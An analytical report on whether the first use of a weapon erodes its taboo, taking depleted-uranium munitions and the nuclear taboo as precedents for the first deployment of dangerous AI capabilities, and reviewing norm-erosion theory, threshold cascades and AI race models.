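# Does a first use erode a weapons taboo? Depleted uranium as a precedent, and the first deployment of dangerous AI capabilities

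## Weapons taboos, depleted uranium and dangerous AI capabilities

A weapons taboo is a widely shared belief that nobody should use a certain kind of weapon, however useful it would be. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and British forces fired ammunition made of depleted uranium, a dense and weakly radioactive metal. The physicist André Gsponer argued in *Depleted-Uranium Weapons* (2008) that this broke a 46-year taboo on using radioactivity in combat and made the use of nuclear weapons more likely. A similar worry about artificial intelligence is that the first state or company to deploy a system able to break into computer networks, or to help someone develop a biological weapon, will make it easier for everyone else to do the same.

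### Norms, taboos and legal bans

A norm is a shared expectation about how actors ought to behave, whether or not it is written into law. A taboo is a norm so strong that people normally do not even consider breaking it, whatever the benefit. A legal ban is a written rule that binds the states that have accepted it. A ban does not always produce much restraint. Human rights treaties forbid torture absolutely, but Lesch notes in *From Norm Violations to Norm Development* (2023) that governments, including democracies, have repeatedly used it.

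Nuclear weapons are closer to the opposite case. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald defines the nuclear taboo as a de facto prohibition on the first use of nuclear weapons. No treaty then outlawed their use as such. The World Court had found in 1996 that using them would generally be unlawful, but could not reach a definite conclusion about use by a state whose survival was at stake. A treaty in force since 2021 bans nuclear weapons for the states that have joined it, but no nuclear-armed state has, so the taboo still rests on belief among the governments that could break it.

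Tannenwald distinguishes the taboo, which is the belief that using the weapon would be wrong, from the mere fact that nobody has used it. A weapon can go unused for decades because leaders fear retaliation or have no occasion to use it. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Tannenwald therefore looks for cases where fear of a nuclear reply cannot explain the restraint. The United States had a monopoly and then an overwhelming lead for about the first ten years of the nuclear age, and it later fought in Vietnam without using the bomb. In 1991 it faced Iraqi troops in open desert, where a small nuclear weapon would have been militarily useful, would have killed few civilians and could not have drawn a nuclear reply. In Gsponer's view, the 1991 war broke a taboo on radioactivity, but it is also some of the better evidence that the taboo on nuclear weapons held.

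Realists, who explain what states do by power and interest, answer that such a taboo cannot be distinguished from prudence or habit. Tannenwald replies that the taboo made nuclear weapons illegitimate, which independently lowered the chance that leaders would use them. In her view, any explanation of the restraint must therefore include the taboo, even if it does not explain most of the restraint.

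The taboo also has what Tannenwald calls a bright line. Any nuclear use crosses it, whether the weapon is a small battlefield one or a large bomb, and puts everyone in a new world. This line did not exist when the bomb was first used. In August 1945 most American leaders regarded the atomic bombings as a continuation of their existing bombing campaign, and about 86 per cent of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved. There were then two conflicting precedents. The bomb had apparently worked as a weapon of terror, which suggested it would be used again. Poison gas suggested the opposite, since armies had used it successfully in the First World War but had not used it in the Second.

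Many officials expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that the world would accept their use as soon as people could obtain them. The Eisenhower administration worked for that outcome. A popular movement, the non-nuclear states at the United Nations and a Soviet campaign to discredit American weapons worked against it, as did Truman's earlier decision to keep the bomb in civilian custody. The bombing of Hiroshima, the most destructive first use of a weapon in history, came before the taboo and helped to provoke it. By Tannenwald's account, the taboo was tentative through the 1950s and took firm hold only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

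### Breach and erosion

A breach is a single act that violates a norm. Norm erosion is a lasting decline in how far a norm restrains actors, or in how many accept it. Either can occur without the other. In *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2013), Deitelhoff and Zimmermann treat a norm as stable while most actors comply and still describe violations as violations, and as eroding when violations become widespread and nobody calls them that any more. A breach that other states condemn may even strengthen the norm, because the condemnation restates it.

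Percy and Sandholtz go further in *Why norms rarely die* (2022), arguing that norms can survive even high levels of non-compliance. They re-examined four norms that other scholars had pronounced dead or dying, including those against torture and unrestricted submarine warfare, and concluded that states had modified or replaced them. This conclusion depends partly on their definition of death, which requires that a norm cease to exist in any form. A norm could survive by that definition and still have eroded, because it could restrain far fewer governments than it once did.

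Deciding what counts as a breach is also difficult. Lesch points out that some court, committee or commission has to judge that an act fell under the norm before it counts as a violation. This matters for depleted uranium because governments that fire it have defended it as conventional ammunition. A government that argues a rule does not cover its weapon leaves the rule standing, at least on paper, instead of attacking it directly as wrong.

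### What depleted uranium is

Natural uranium contains about 0.72 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily in reactors and bombs. Enrichment concentrates that isotope in one part of the material and leaves the rest as depleted uranium (DU). Military DU is about 99.8 per cent uranium-238, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in *Depleted Uranium*. It weighs about 19 grams per cubic centimetre, 70 per cent more than lead. It is a little under 60 per cent as radioactive as the uranium in natural ore, at 14.8 becquerels (atomic disintegrations per second) per milligram against 25.4. Ore also contains radium and other decay products that give off more penetrating radiation, but processing removes nearly all of them.

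Density explains most of why it pierces armour. A rod that strikes at very high speed can penetrate, at best, to a depth of

depth = rod length × √(density of rod ÷ density of target)

Steel has a density of 7.8 grams per cubic centimetre, so the factor for uranium against steel is about 1.5. In theory, a typical 60-centimetre rod could go through 90 centimetres of steel. Gsponer reports that in practice it goes through about 60, because tank guns fire at 1,200 to 1,700 metres per second and the formula holds fully only at speeds near 4,000.

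Tungsten is just as dense, so the formula gives no reason to prefer uranium. But as a uranium rod bores into armour, its tip shears away in a way that keeps the point sharp. Uranium also ignites on impact, and the burning fragments add to the damage inside the vehicle. Gsponer puts the resulting advantage in penetration at only about 10 per cent, and only for long rods against thick tank armour. Unlike a nuclear weapon, which destroys by means of a nuclear reaction, a DU round would work just as well against a tank if the metal were not radioactive.

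The impact leaves dust that is hazardous in two ways. Uranium is a toxic heavy metal that damages the kidneys. It is also radioactive, emitting mainly alpha particles, which travel about a centimetre in air and barely enter the dead outer layer of the skin, so the radiation matters chiefly once the metal is inside the body. According to the IAEA's calculations, a person who swallows DU reaches the safety limit for the kidneys before the public radiation limit of 1 millisievert a year, while a person who inhales the dust reaches the radiation limit first. The usual summary, that the chemical harm comes first, therefore holds for swallowed DU but not for inhaled dust.

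The radiation dose depends on when and where a person is exposed. In a 2009 brief, the IAEA estimated that soldiers who enter a tank shortly after a DU round has hit it could receive up to a few tens of millisieverts, which is more than the 20 millisieverts a year that international standards allow for radiation workers. Someone who later breathes stirred-up dust at the same spot receives a dose about a thousand times smaller. Residents of areas with DU residues would receive a few thousandths of a millisievert a year, well below what they get from natural sources. The radioactivity is a by-product of the weapon, and the doses are usually small.

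### Dangerous AI capabilities and four ways to deploy them

In this report, an AI capability is dangerous if it could substantially help people cause death or damage on a large scale. One example is offensive cyber capability, the ability to find flaws in software and use them to break into other people's systems. Another is the ability to help with biological weapons, such as by giving guidance that would let people without the necessary training produce a dangerous pathogen. The same skills have legitimate uses, since engineers need to find software flaws to repair them and vaccine research draws on much of the same biology.

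For this reason, the danger is hard to judge from the system alone. The usual measure is uplift, which is how much more harm a person or group could do with an AI system than without it. A state laboratory of trained virologists may gain little from a model that would help a novice overcome several obstacles. Uplift also depends on what else is available, including textbooks, search engines and rival models.

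The first use of ammunition clearly means the first time someone fires it at a real adversary, rather than builds or tests it. But the first deployment of an AI capability can mean any of four acts.

In a restricted release, the developer gives access to chosen customers or partners. It knows who they are and can cut them off. A public release opens the system to anyone who signs up, usually as a service that runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can still filter requests or withdraw the model. In an open-weights release, the developer publishes the model's trained parameters for anyone to download. Users can then run copies on their own machines and remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Operational use by a state means that a military or intelligence service uses the capability against an adversary, often in secret.

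Only operational use closely resembles firing a shell. Release is more like supplying arms, because the harm depends on what somebody else does. The acts also differ as precedents. Competitors learn of a public release at once and can cite it in their own defence. A covert operation cannot set an example until someone exposes it, and even then the responsible state may never offer a justification for others to accept or reject.

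It is also less clear what norm a first deployment of dangerous AI capabilities would erode. States have banned biological weapons by treaty, and a norm against them long predates AI. No comparable taboo covers computer intrusion, and expectations about which models a company may release are only a few years old. The encyclopedia entry *Norms* (Dal Mastio and Panizza, 2026) cites research on autonomous weapons by Bode and Huelss, who found that norms can grow out of development, testing and deployment without public debate or legal text. Where no settled norm exists, a first deployment may create one by showing what is treated as acceptable.

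### Four tests of erosion

A breach may or may not weaken a norm, so a claim of erosion needs evidence from after the breach. Four tests cover most of what "erosion" could mean.

1. Did the first user repeat the act? A government may do something once, regret it or treat it as an exception, and return to the norm. Repetition suggests that the act has become part of its normal practice.
2. Did others adopt it? A norm is a shared expectation, and one powerful state that ignores it does not show that anyone else has stopped feeling bound.
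3. Did its justification win acceptance? Conduct alone is ambiguous. Followers may act in secret because they still expect condemnation, and a state may abstain only because the weapon is expensive, while seeing nothing wrong with it.
4. Did it spread to more dangerous weapons or capabilities? A tolerated breach could stop where it began. Gsponer's most serious claim is that DU opens the way to nuclear use, and no amount of further DU firing would establish that.

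These overlap with four indicators of a norm's robustness that Deitelhoff and Zimmermann proposed in 2019, as reported by Dal Mastio and Panizza: whether actors accept the norm in treaties and in what they say, how third parties react to violations, how far actors comply, and whether institutions build the norm into their own rules. Repetition and adoption concern compliance, while acceptance of a justification can be seen in what actors say and how third parties react. Spread has no counterpart, because the indicators measure one norm at a time and Gsponer's argument is about spread from one norm to a neighbouring one.

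The atomic bomb shows that the tests can give different results, and that the results can change over time. The United States has not used the bomb in war since Nagasaki, and no other state ever has. But in 1945 the American public widely accepted the government's justification for using it. An observer who checked only public approval in that year would have made the same forecast as Admiral Radford.

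### What would have happened anyway

Even if others clearly adopted a weapon after its first use, that does not show that the precedent influenced them. Suppose a follower uses a weapon with probability *p*₁ after someone else has gone first, and would have used it with probability *p*₀ if nobody had. The effect of the precedent is *p*₁ − *p*₀. Records of what followers did are direct evidence only about *p*₁, because *p*₀ describes what would have happened without the first use.

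DU shows how hard it is to infer a precedent's effect from later use or later restraint. Gsponer recounts that the US Department of Defense decided in 1978 to make bullets from DU, and armed ground-attack aircraft with it to stop Soviet tanks. An army that already owned such rounds and met enemy armour after 1991 had a reason to fire them whether or not anyone had done so before. Gsponer also notes that no country which had decided against DU penetrators changed its policy after the Gulf War. This is some evidence against a precedent effect, but those countries could readily use tungsten instead, so they may have had little reason to adopt DU even if the war had set a precedent.

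Tannenwald faces the same problem in explaining why nuclear weapons were not used. The years without nuclear use were also years without a conventional war between the major powers, in a world split into two blocs with accepted spheres of influence, and any of these conditions might account for part of the restraint. No single case can separate such causes. Evidence on timing helps, such as whether the follower had begun its preparations before the first use, and so do records in which decision-makers cite the precedent as a reason. Comparisons with similar weapons also help, as do experiments that show a precedent to some participants and not to others.

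The effect of a precedent is probably even harder to isolate for AI, because rival developers use similar methods and hardware and tend to reach similar capabilities at around the same time. If one company releases a hazardous model and another follows six weeks later, the second may have planned its release for months. The first release might still have led the second company to release earlier or with weaker safeguards, so it is too narrow to ask only whether the second company would have released at all.

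## Theory: how one breach could lead others to follow, or not

### The follower's calculation

A first use can influence a follower only by changing something the follower takes into account. Suppose a government or company is considering an act that someone else has just done for the first time. In favour of following are the benefit of the act itself (*B*) and the cost of lagging behind those who already do it (*L*). Against it are the penalty the follower expects (*P*) and the weight it gives to the harm that its own act would add (*H*). It follows when

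*B* + *L* > *P* + *H*

The penalty includes sanctions, retaliation, lawsuits and disgrace, each weighted by its probability. *H* depends on how much the actor cares about the harm as well as how large the harm is, so *H* is zero for an actor indifferent to its victims, however many there are.

A first use can change all four terms. It shows whether the weapon or capability works, which raises *B* if it succeeds and lowers *B* if it disappoints. *L* is zero until someone acts, because there is nobody to lag behind, and it rises once a rival has an advantage. In the laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players took account of their opponent's previous choice, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

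*P* depends on how others treat the first user, since that is the best evidence of how they would treat a second. *P* also depends on who the first user was. A state that has just used a weapon is badly placed to punish the next user, so if that state was also the main enforcer of the norm, *P* falls even when everyone else objects.

*H* usually falls too. If one supplier already offers a harmful capability, a second supplier adds less danger than the first did. Rules that judge an AI release by its marginal risk rely on this reasoning. But haste can raise *H*. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability, so a follower's hurried version could be more dangerous than the original.

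The numbers below are invented and only illustrate how the terms combine.

| Situation | *B* | *L* | *P* | *H* | Comparison | Follows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any use | 4 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 4 against 8 | No |
| After an unpunished first use | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 7 against 3.5 | Yes |
| After a punished first use | 5 | 2 | 8 | 1.5 | 7 against 9.5 | No |

In this example, other states would have to raise the expected penalty above 5.5 to stop the follower. If they left *P* at its original level of 5, the follower would compare 7 with 6.5 and go ahead, because the first use has made following more attractive in other ways.

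If the benefit to an army had been 9 from the start, it would not have needed a precedent, since 9 exceeds 8. An actor with an *H* of 10 would hold back even after an unpunished first use. The precedent changes the decisions only of actors between these extremes, and how many there are is an empirical question.

The calculation of gains and losses fits ordinary norms better than taboos, because people under a taboo normally never make it. A breach might then matter mainly because it leads people to consider the act as an option, before anyone has worked out whether they would gain from it.

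### Threshold cascades

Each new follower also changes the situation for the next one. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number of others who must act before that person will. At that number, the benefits of acting begin to exceed the costs for that person. The follower in the table has a threshold of one if nobody punishes the first user.

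If ten actors have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the actor with threshold 0 goes first without an example. That is enough for the actor with threshold 1, the two of them are enough for the actor with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have acted. If the second actor's threshold is 2 instead of 1 and the others are unchanged, the first actor still acts, but the cascade stops there because nobody else is willing to act after seeing only one other do so.

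Granovetter's own example was a crowd of 100 and a possible riot. A newspaper would report a mob of radicals in one case and a lone troublemaker watched by solid citizens in the other, although the two crowds differ by one person's threshold. In general, if *r*(*t*) is the share of the group that has acted by round *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share whose thresholds are no higher than *x*, then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

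and the process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*.

The example shows that a norm can be weak even when nobody follows a first use, which is a reason to apply the test of adoption cautiously. Eight of the nine bystanders have the same thresholds as in the group where everyone acted. The restraint is also fragile. If the actor with threshold 9 goes ahead for some unrelated reason, the count reaches two, both actors with threshold 2 join in, and the rest follow.

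Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that, in Granovetter's model, a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour can make outcomes less sensitive to such small differences, and so more predictable. An occasional unprompted act can probably bridge a gap between thresholds that would otherwise stop a cascade. If so, relying for long on a norm that holds only because one actor happens to have a high threshold would be unwise.

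The model counts every actor equally, although a first use by the United States presumably influences others more than one by a small state. It also assumes that everyone can see who has acted, but covert operations are hidden. In the simple version, actors never stop once they have started, although armies did stop using poison gas. No one can measure a government's threshold in advance. Because Granovetter takes thresholds as given, the model can describe how a precedent spreads but can't explain why one government needs one example and another needs five.

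### Clear lines and lines of degree

Some norms may be easier to keep because everyone can tell when someone has broken them. In the 1960s, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies in a limited war observe limits more reliably when the limit is a difference in kind rather than degree. They usually cannot negotiate, so each has to guess where the other would stop. "No gas" is an obvious limit, while "only a little gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom, and two enemies are unlikely to settle on the same answers without talking. Once one side has broken a limit like "no gas", there is no obvious next place for both to stop.

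The bright line around nuclear use is a limit of this kind. A clear line raises the penalty a potential follower expects, because other states can agree that a violation has occurred before they decide how to respond. But everyone also notices when a violation goes unpunished, so the expected penalty may then fall further than it would after an ambiguous act.

The help an AI system gives is mostly a matter of degree. Each model helps a little more than the last, and a developer can truthfully describe almost any release as a small step. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the danger a "boiling frog" scenario, in which small additions to risk accumulate until someone releases an unacceptably dangerous model. If each of twenty releases were 5 per cent riskier than the one before, no single release would stand out, but the last would be more than two and a half times as risky as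 the starting point. The report's remedy is to decide on a tolerable level of risk first and measure each addition against it. A numerical limit of this kind still separates risks only by degree, and it needs an agreed way of measuring them. Publishing a model's weights is closer to a difference in kind, because a developer either has done it or has not.

### The unilateralist's curse

Granovetter's cascade needs someone with a threshold of zero. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why such an actor is likely to exist even when everyone means well. They imagine several actors, any of whom could take some step alone. All of them care only about the common good, and each estimates the value of the step with an independent random error. Suppose the step is in fact harmful. If each of *n* actors has a probability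 *p* of mistakenly judging it beneficial, the probability that at least one of them takes it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.1 and *n* = 5, the probability that at least one actor makes the mistake is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. With twenty actors it is 88 per cent. The outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate in the group, not the average. One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, believing they could do little harm.

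This argument about who acts first also applies to followers. The first actor to take a contested step is likely to be the one that most overestimates its value, so a follower who treats the first use as evidence that the act is worthwhile or harmless is relying on an unusually optimistic judgment. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that each actor ask what the step would be worth if everyone else had judged it a mistake. In one of their examples, this raises the minimum estimated value at which an actor should proceed from zero to 0.54 standard deviations of the estimation error with two actors, and to 1 with four.

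The formula assumes independent errors, but AI developers read much of the same research and often run similar tests, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, the probability of a harmful release would stay at 10 per cent however many developers there were. Pure goodwill is also a doubtful assumption for companies that profit from a release. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that past experience does not clearly support their principle of deferring to the group.

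### Models of an AI race

An actor may go ahead because it fears what a rival will do, even if the rival has not acted. Bostrom and colleagues recount that the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain a chain reaction and decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Although no one had used such a weapon, falling behind seemed more dangerous to Rotblat because he believed that someone would.

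Race models focus on this disadvantage. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

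Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the gain is ε*se*/μ. The cost is the extra danger in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is ε/*n*. The two balance when

*s* = μ / (*en*)

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams choose 0.2, and it is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions, while five still run a 60 per cent risk.

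In this model, the chance of disaster for two teams at full enmity rises from 50 to 67 per cent when each team knows its own capability, whether or not it also knows the other's. A first deployment reveals something about the leader's capability to its rivals, so it could make a race more dangerous without changing anyone's opinion of what is permissible.

The model cannot show the effect of a precedent, though, because all the teams choose at once and none of them responds to what another has done. It also leaves out punishment and assumes that only the winner matters. The assumption about the winner may be reasonable for an all-powerful first AI, but it does not fit hazardous models released one after another, each of which can do harm.

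Several recent models reach different conclusions about whether competitors can restrain themselves, largely because they treat the harm differently. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country's payoff is its own capability minus some multiple of its opponent's. If safety work slows progress, a country that pauses falls behind, so both reduce safety to the minimum. This result follows almost directly from the payoff, which has no term for a catastrophe.

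Accounting for the catastrophe does not necessarily discourage a country from going first. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the catastrophe harms the leader and the follower equally, so it does not affect a country's choice between leading and following. *H* is then effectively zero, however terrible the outcome. If an actor believes it is safer than its rival, a worse catastrophe gives it even more reason to go first, so the competitors most worried about catastrophe may race hardest.

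Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a less gloomy conclusion about superintelligence. Two states each choose whether to race, at a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or to pause. The cost of a catastrophe can exceed the value of winning safely. Depending on that cost, the gap between the states, the winner's advantage and the uncertainty about the technology, there are four possible results:

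- **Safe harmony:** both states pause, because racing is too dangerous whatever the other does.
- **Preemption:** both race, because each fears the other's lead more than the catastrophe.
- **Trust:** both prefer a mutual pause, but each will race if it expects the other to.
- **Subversion:** the leading state pauses and the lagging one races to overtake it.

A first breach therefore matters most under trust, where it can turn a pause into a race. Under preemption both states would have raced anyway, and under safe harmony the other state would keep its pause. Observers cannot easily tell which of these situations applies, because the states' choices depend on how dangerous each government believes the technology to be.

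The model's 15 per cent comes from surveys of expert opinion, and it uses two states to represent a world with many more actors. More seriously, a catastrophe in the model ruins the state that caused it, whereas a company whose AI model helps a stranger attack a hospital network mostly harms other people. The company therefore has less reason for restraint than a state facing its own destruction, unless courts or governments make it pay.

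### Restraint under observation

Unlike most of these models, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has two firms that observe each other over time and continuously adjust how fast they increase their capabilities. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research, rises at a fixed speed *g*, slower than the firms' maximum speed of 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

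The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", a single measure of how dangerous it is to race from the safety threshold. If it is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival always races, so a permanent race is not an equilibrium when firms respond only to current positions. Between the two values, both racing and restraint are stable.

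With *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, those limits are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case at 0.9, where both firms would be better off keeping to the safe pace. But if its rival never slows down, the leader gets a payoff of 0.3396 by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing at once, so it races, even though the difference is under 2 per cent.

Both firms can sustain restraint by keeping to the safe pace until either departs from it, and then racing forever. A single breach then has the greatest possible effect, and the prospect of that effect deters both firms. A strong reaction to a first violation therefore does not always mean that the norm was weak beforehand. However, after a breach, both firms might prefer to forgive it. If they expected to do so, the threat would no longer deter a breach. The model excludes this possibility by not letting them renegotiate.

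Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. The longer a cheating firm can hide a capability, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint survives only if that period is short enough. Armstrong and colleagues found that information about capabilities is dangerous, but in their race each team chooses once, so the information only helps a team judge how much risk to take. When firms can respond to each other, it also lets them detect and deter cheating.

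Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much two motives contribute to racing. Each laboratory wants to win the commercial prize, which belongs in *L*, and it bears only part of the danger it creates, which lowers *H*. In Gan's illustrative calibration, three competing laboratories go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in 18 months. A common rule on how much computing power they devote to research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 4 per cent. Removing the contest for the prize before the other motive closes more than 90 per cent of the gap between these probabilities. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap.

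These percentages are less informative than they look, because Gan assumed that racing laboratories put half their computing power into research and then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. The contest therefore accounts for whatever the other motives do not. For transitions shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest would produce that half share.

The result on restraint by one laboratory depends less on the exact figures. When one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, the others slow only part of the way, so the industry gets much less safety than it would from a rule that bound everyone. If this is right, a developer that declines to go first does little to hold back the rest. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety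 audits but sets no penalties or speed limit, so in the model it does not slow the race.

The discussion so far covers only whether a developer deploys a model, but a developer can also choose who gets it first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a laboratory that can release a new model to the public or give it to defenders before attackers can get it. Its case study is Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. Giving both sides the same improvement increases attacks without making the defenders better off, but a temporary lead does help them. That lead lasts only until attackers get an equally capable model, so a second developer that publicly released one would end it, however carefully the first had behaved.

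### Does the norm itself weaken?

The models above explain conduct by costs and benefits, but they do not explain whether anyone still thinks the act is wrong. Scholars of international relations are divided on that question, and part of their disagreement is about measurement. The review chapter *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) notes that some researchers judge a norm by its legal form, others by how far states comply or how far they agree with it, and that they have often reached competing conclusions.

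The political scientists Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn give the most pessimistic account. In a 2012 article, which Deitelhoff and Zimmermann summarise, they argued that norms erode when violations go unpunished. They expect more violations to follow an unpunished breach, until states stop calling the new practice a violation and the norm disappears. This resembles Granovetter's cascade, with the lack of punishment lowering the thresholds.

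*Norm challenges and norm death* (Panke and Petersohn, 2016) argues from six case studies that a norm's survival depends on more than whether violators are punished. In its account, a challenge succeeds only if the challengers are stronger than the norm's defenders. When they are, a precise norm in a changing environment dies, because nobody can reinterpret it to fit the new situation. A vague norm in a stable environment survives with a narrower scope. A precise rule may deter more violations, as Schelling argued, but these findings suggest it may also be more likely to collapse once a powerful state has decided to break it.

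Deitelhoff and Zimmermann object that the effect of an unpunished breach depends on what the parties then argue about. In a dispute over application, everyone accepts the norm but disagrees about whether it covers the case. Such disputes are routine, since no one who drafts a rule can foresee every situation, and they often make the rule more exact. Their example is the "responsibility to protect", the principle that governments must protect people from mass atrocities. In a dispute over validity, one side denies that the norm deserves to be obeyed. Their example is the ban on commercial whaling, where an argument about application turned into one about whether the ban was justified.

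By this reasoning, a first user that claims an exception does little damage to the norm if others still call the act a violation. Erosion is most likely when parties persistently challenge the norm's validity. But Deitelhoff and Zimmermann accept that constant violation eventually destroys a norm, whatever the parties say. Their distinction between claiming an exception and challenging validity is also harder to draw in practice than in theory, because enough exceptions may leave little of the rule to obey.

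The political scientist Charli Carpenter draws a related distinction in Duck of Minerva's *death to norms* (2012), a blog post about Ryder McKeown's study of American interrogation after 2001. McKeown argued that the Bush administration had campaigned against the norm on torture as well as violating it. Carpenter doubts his evidence because it relied heavily on the American public's apathy, when the reaction of other states was more relevant. But she agrees that openly claiming a norm does not apply is different from breaking it and denying having done so. If the open claim does more damage, campaigners who press a government to explain its legal position on a secret practice may get an answer that weakens the norm further. On the same assumption, a covert first use would harm the norm less than a public one with a confident justification.

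Percy and Sandholtz reject the prediction that the norm will disappear, because the norms they re-examined had changed rather than died. They argue that a norm's place in a wider structure of related rules helps it recover. After an unpunished breach, they would expect compliance to fall for a time and perhaps return, the norm to continue in a modified form, or another norm to replace it. They would expect the norm to disappear only if the activity it regulates also disappeared.

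The historical evidence that norms recover is useful, but recovery is hard to test over a short period because almost any decline could eventually turn out to be temporary. A government deciding whether to follow a rival this year will care more about this year's penalty than about whether the norm recovers in thirty years.

Governments rarely reject a norm outright, according to Grigorescu and Replogle (2016), in *Interactions between International Norms*. They list five responses to pressure from a norm: yielding to it, ignoring it, arguing against it, accepting only part of it, or accepting it together with another norm that changes what it requires. They think governments most often choose one of the last two. Before the Second World War, for example, some states accepted that armies should spare civilians but applied this only to "civilised" nations and treated colonial wars as exceptions,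 so the norm remained in place but protected fewer people.

On this view, when a breach goes unpunished, the first user's narrower reading of the norm usually stands and later users can rely on it. Grigorescu and Replogle add that reinterpreting one norm can change the strength of overlapping norms, whether or not anyone intends this. A government that classes depleted uranium as conventional ammunition narrows any norm against radioactive weapons. This could weaken the norm against nuclear weapons, because radioactivity would count for less as an objection to them. It could also strengthen that norm, by making the nuclear explosion the one line that nobody may cross.

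## Did depleted uranium break a taboo? The argument and the legal texts

A government that classes DU as conventional ammunition narrows a norm against radioactive weapons only if the norm covered DU to begin with. Gsponer maintains that it did. The argument has five steps:

1. DU is a nuclear material under the IAEA's Statute.
2. From 1945 to 1991 a taboo stopped armies from deliberately using radioactivity in combat, and the firing of DU in Iraq broke it.
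3. Most political leaders and shapers of public opinion did not object.
4. This created a military and legal precedent for new kinds of nuclear weapon that would leave little radioactivity behind.
5. The use of nuclear weapons therefore became more probable.

Gsponer also claims that military planners foresaw the precedent and used DU partly to set it. The five steps do not depend on this claim, because an act can set a precedent even if no one intends it to.

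### A nuclear material by definition

The definition comes from Article XX of the IAEA's Statute, in force since 1957. Gsponer explains that it covers two groups of materials. Special fissionable material, such as plutonium or enriched uranium, can fuel a reactor or a fission bomb. Source material is anything a plant or reactor can convert into special fissionable material, including DU, natural uranium and thorium, so the first step of the argument is correct.

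But it establishes little about weapons. The Statute sorts materials by what someone could make from them, not by how radioactive or harmful they are, because inspectors need to know where the ingredients of a bomb might come from. Tritium is radioactive and helps power hydrogen bombs, yet it falls outside the definition. In the IAEA's accounting, a ton of DU counts the same as 50 grams of special fissionable material.

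Gsponer regards such adjustments as part of a long effort to make DU seem ordinary. The London Guidelines on nuclear exports, for example, exempt source material used only in "non-nuclear activities" such as the production of alloys, and the exporting government decides whether a sale qualifies. The exemption supports part of Gsponer's argument, because governments had to take DU out of a nuclear category before they could trade it as an ordinary metal, but it does not show that anyone believed firing DU was wrong.

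### The 10 per cent advantage and the question of motive

The argument about motive works by elimination. If DU is hardly better than tungsten, the armed forces must have had another reason to choose it, and radioactivity is the one basic property that sets uranium apart.

Gsponer documents uranium's small advantage over tungsten well. One study for the US Army put it at 5 to 10 per cent at best, and an Army researcher put it at 10 per cent. Published curves show uranium 20 to 25 per cent ahead at 1,200 metres per second but only 5 to 15 per cent ahead at 1,700, and above about 1,850 tungsten does slightly better. All these figures measure how deep a rod goes into very thick steel. When testers measured whether a round could get through a plate, they found no significant difference, because tungsten makes a wider hole and knocks more metal off the far side. That test used medium-calibre ammunition,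 so the result may not hold for the long rods that tanks fire.

A small advantage in penetration can also matter a lot against armour of a fixed thickness. A rod that penetrates 55 centimetres will not get through a 58-centimetre plate, but one that goes 10 per cent deeper will. Gsponer replies that tungsten rounds can defeat any existing tank, and that most Iraqi tanks were not of the latest Soviet generation. This is a reasonable criticism of the decision to fire DU in 1991, but the United States had chosen the ammunition in the 1970s, with better-protected Soviet tanks in mind.

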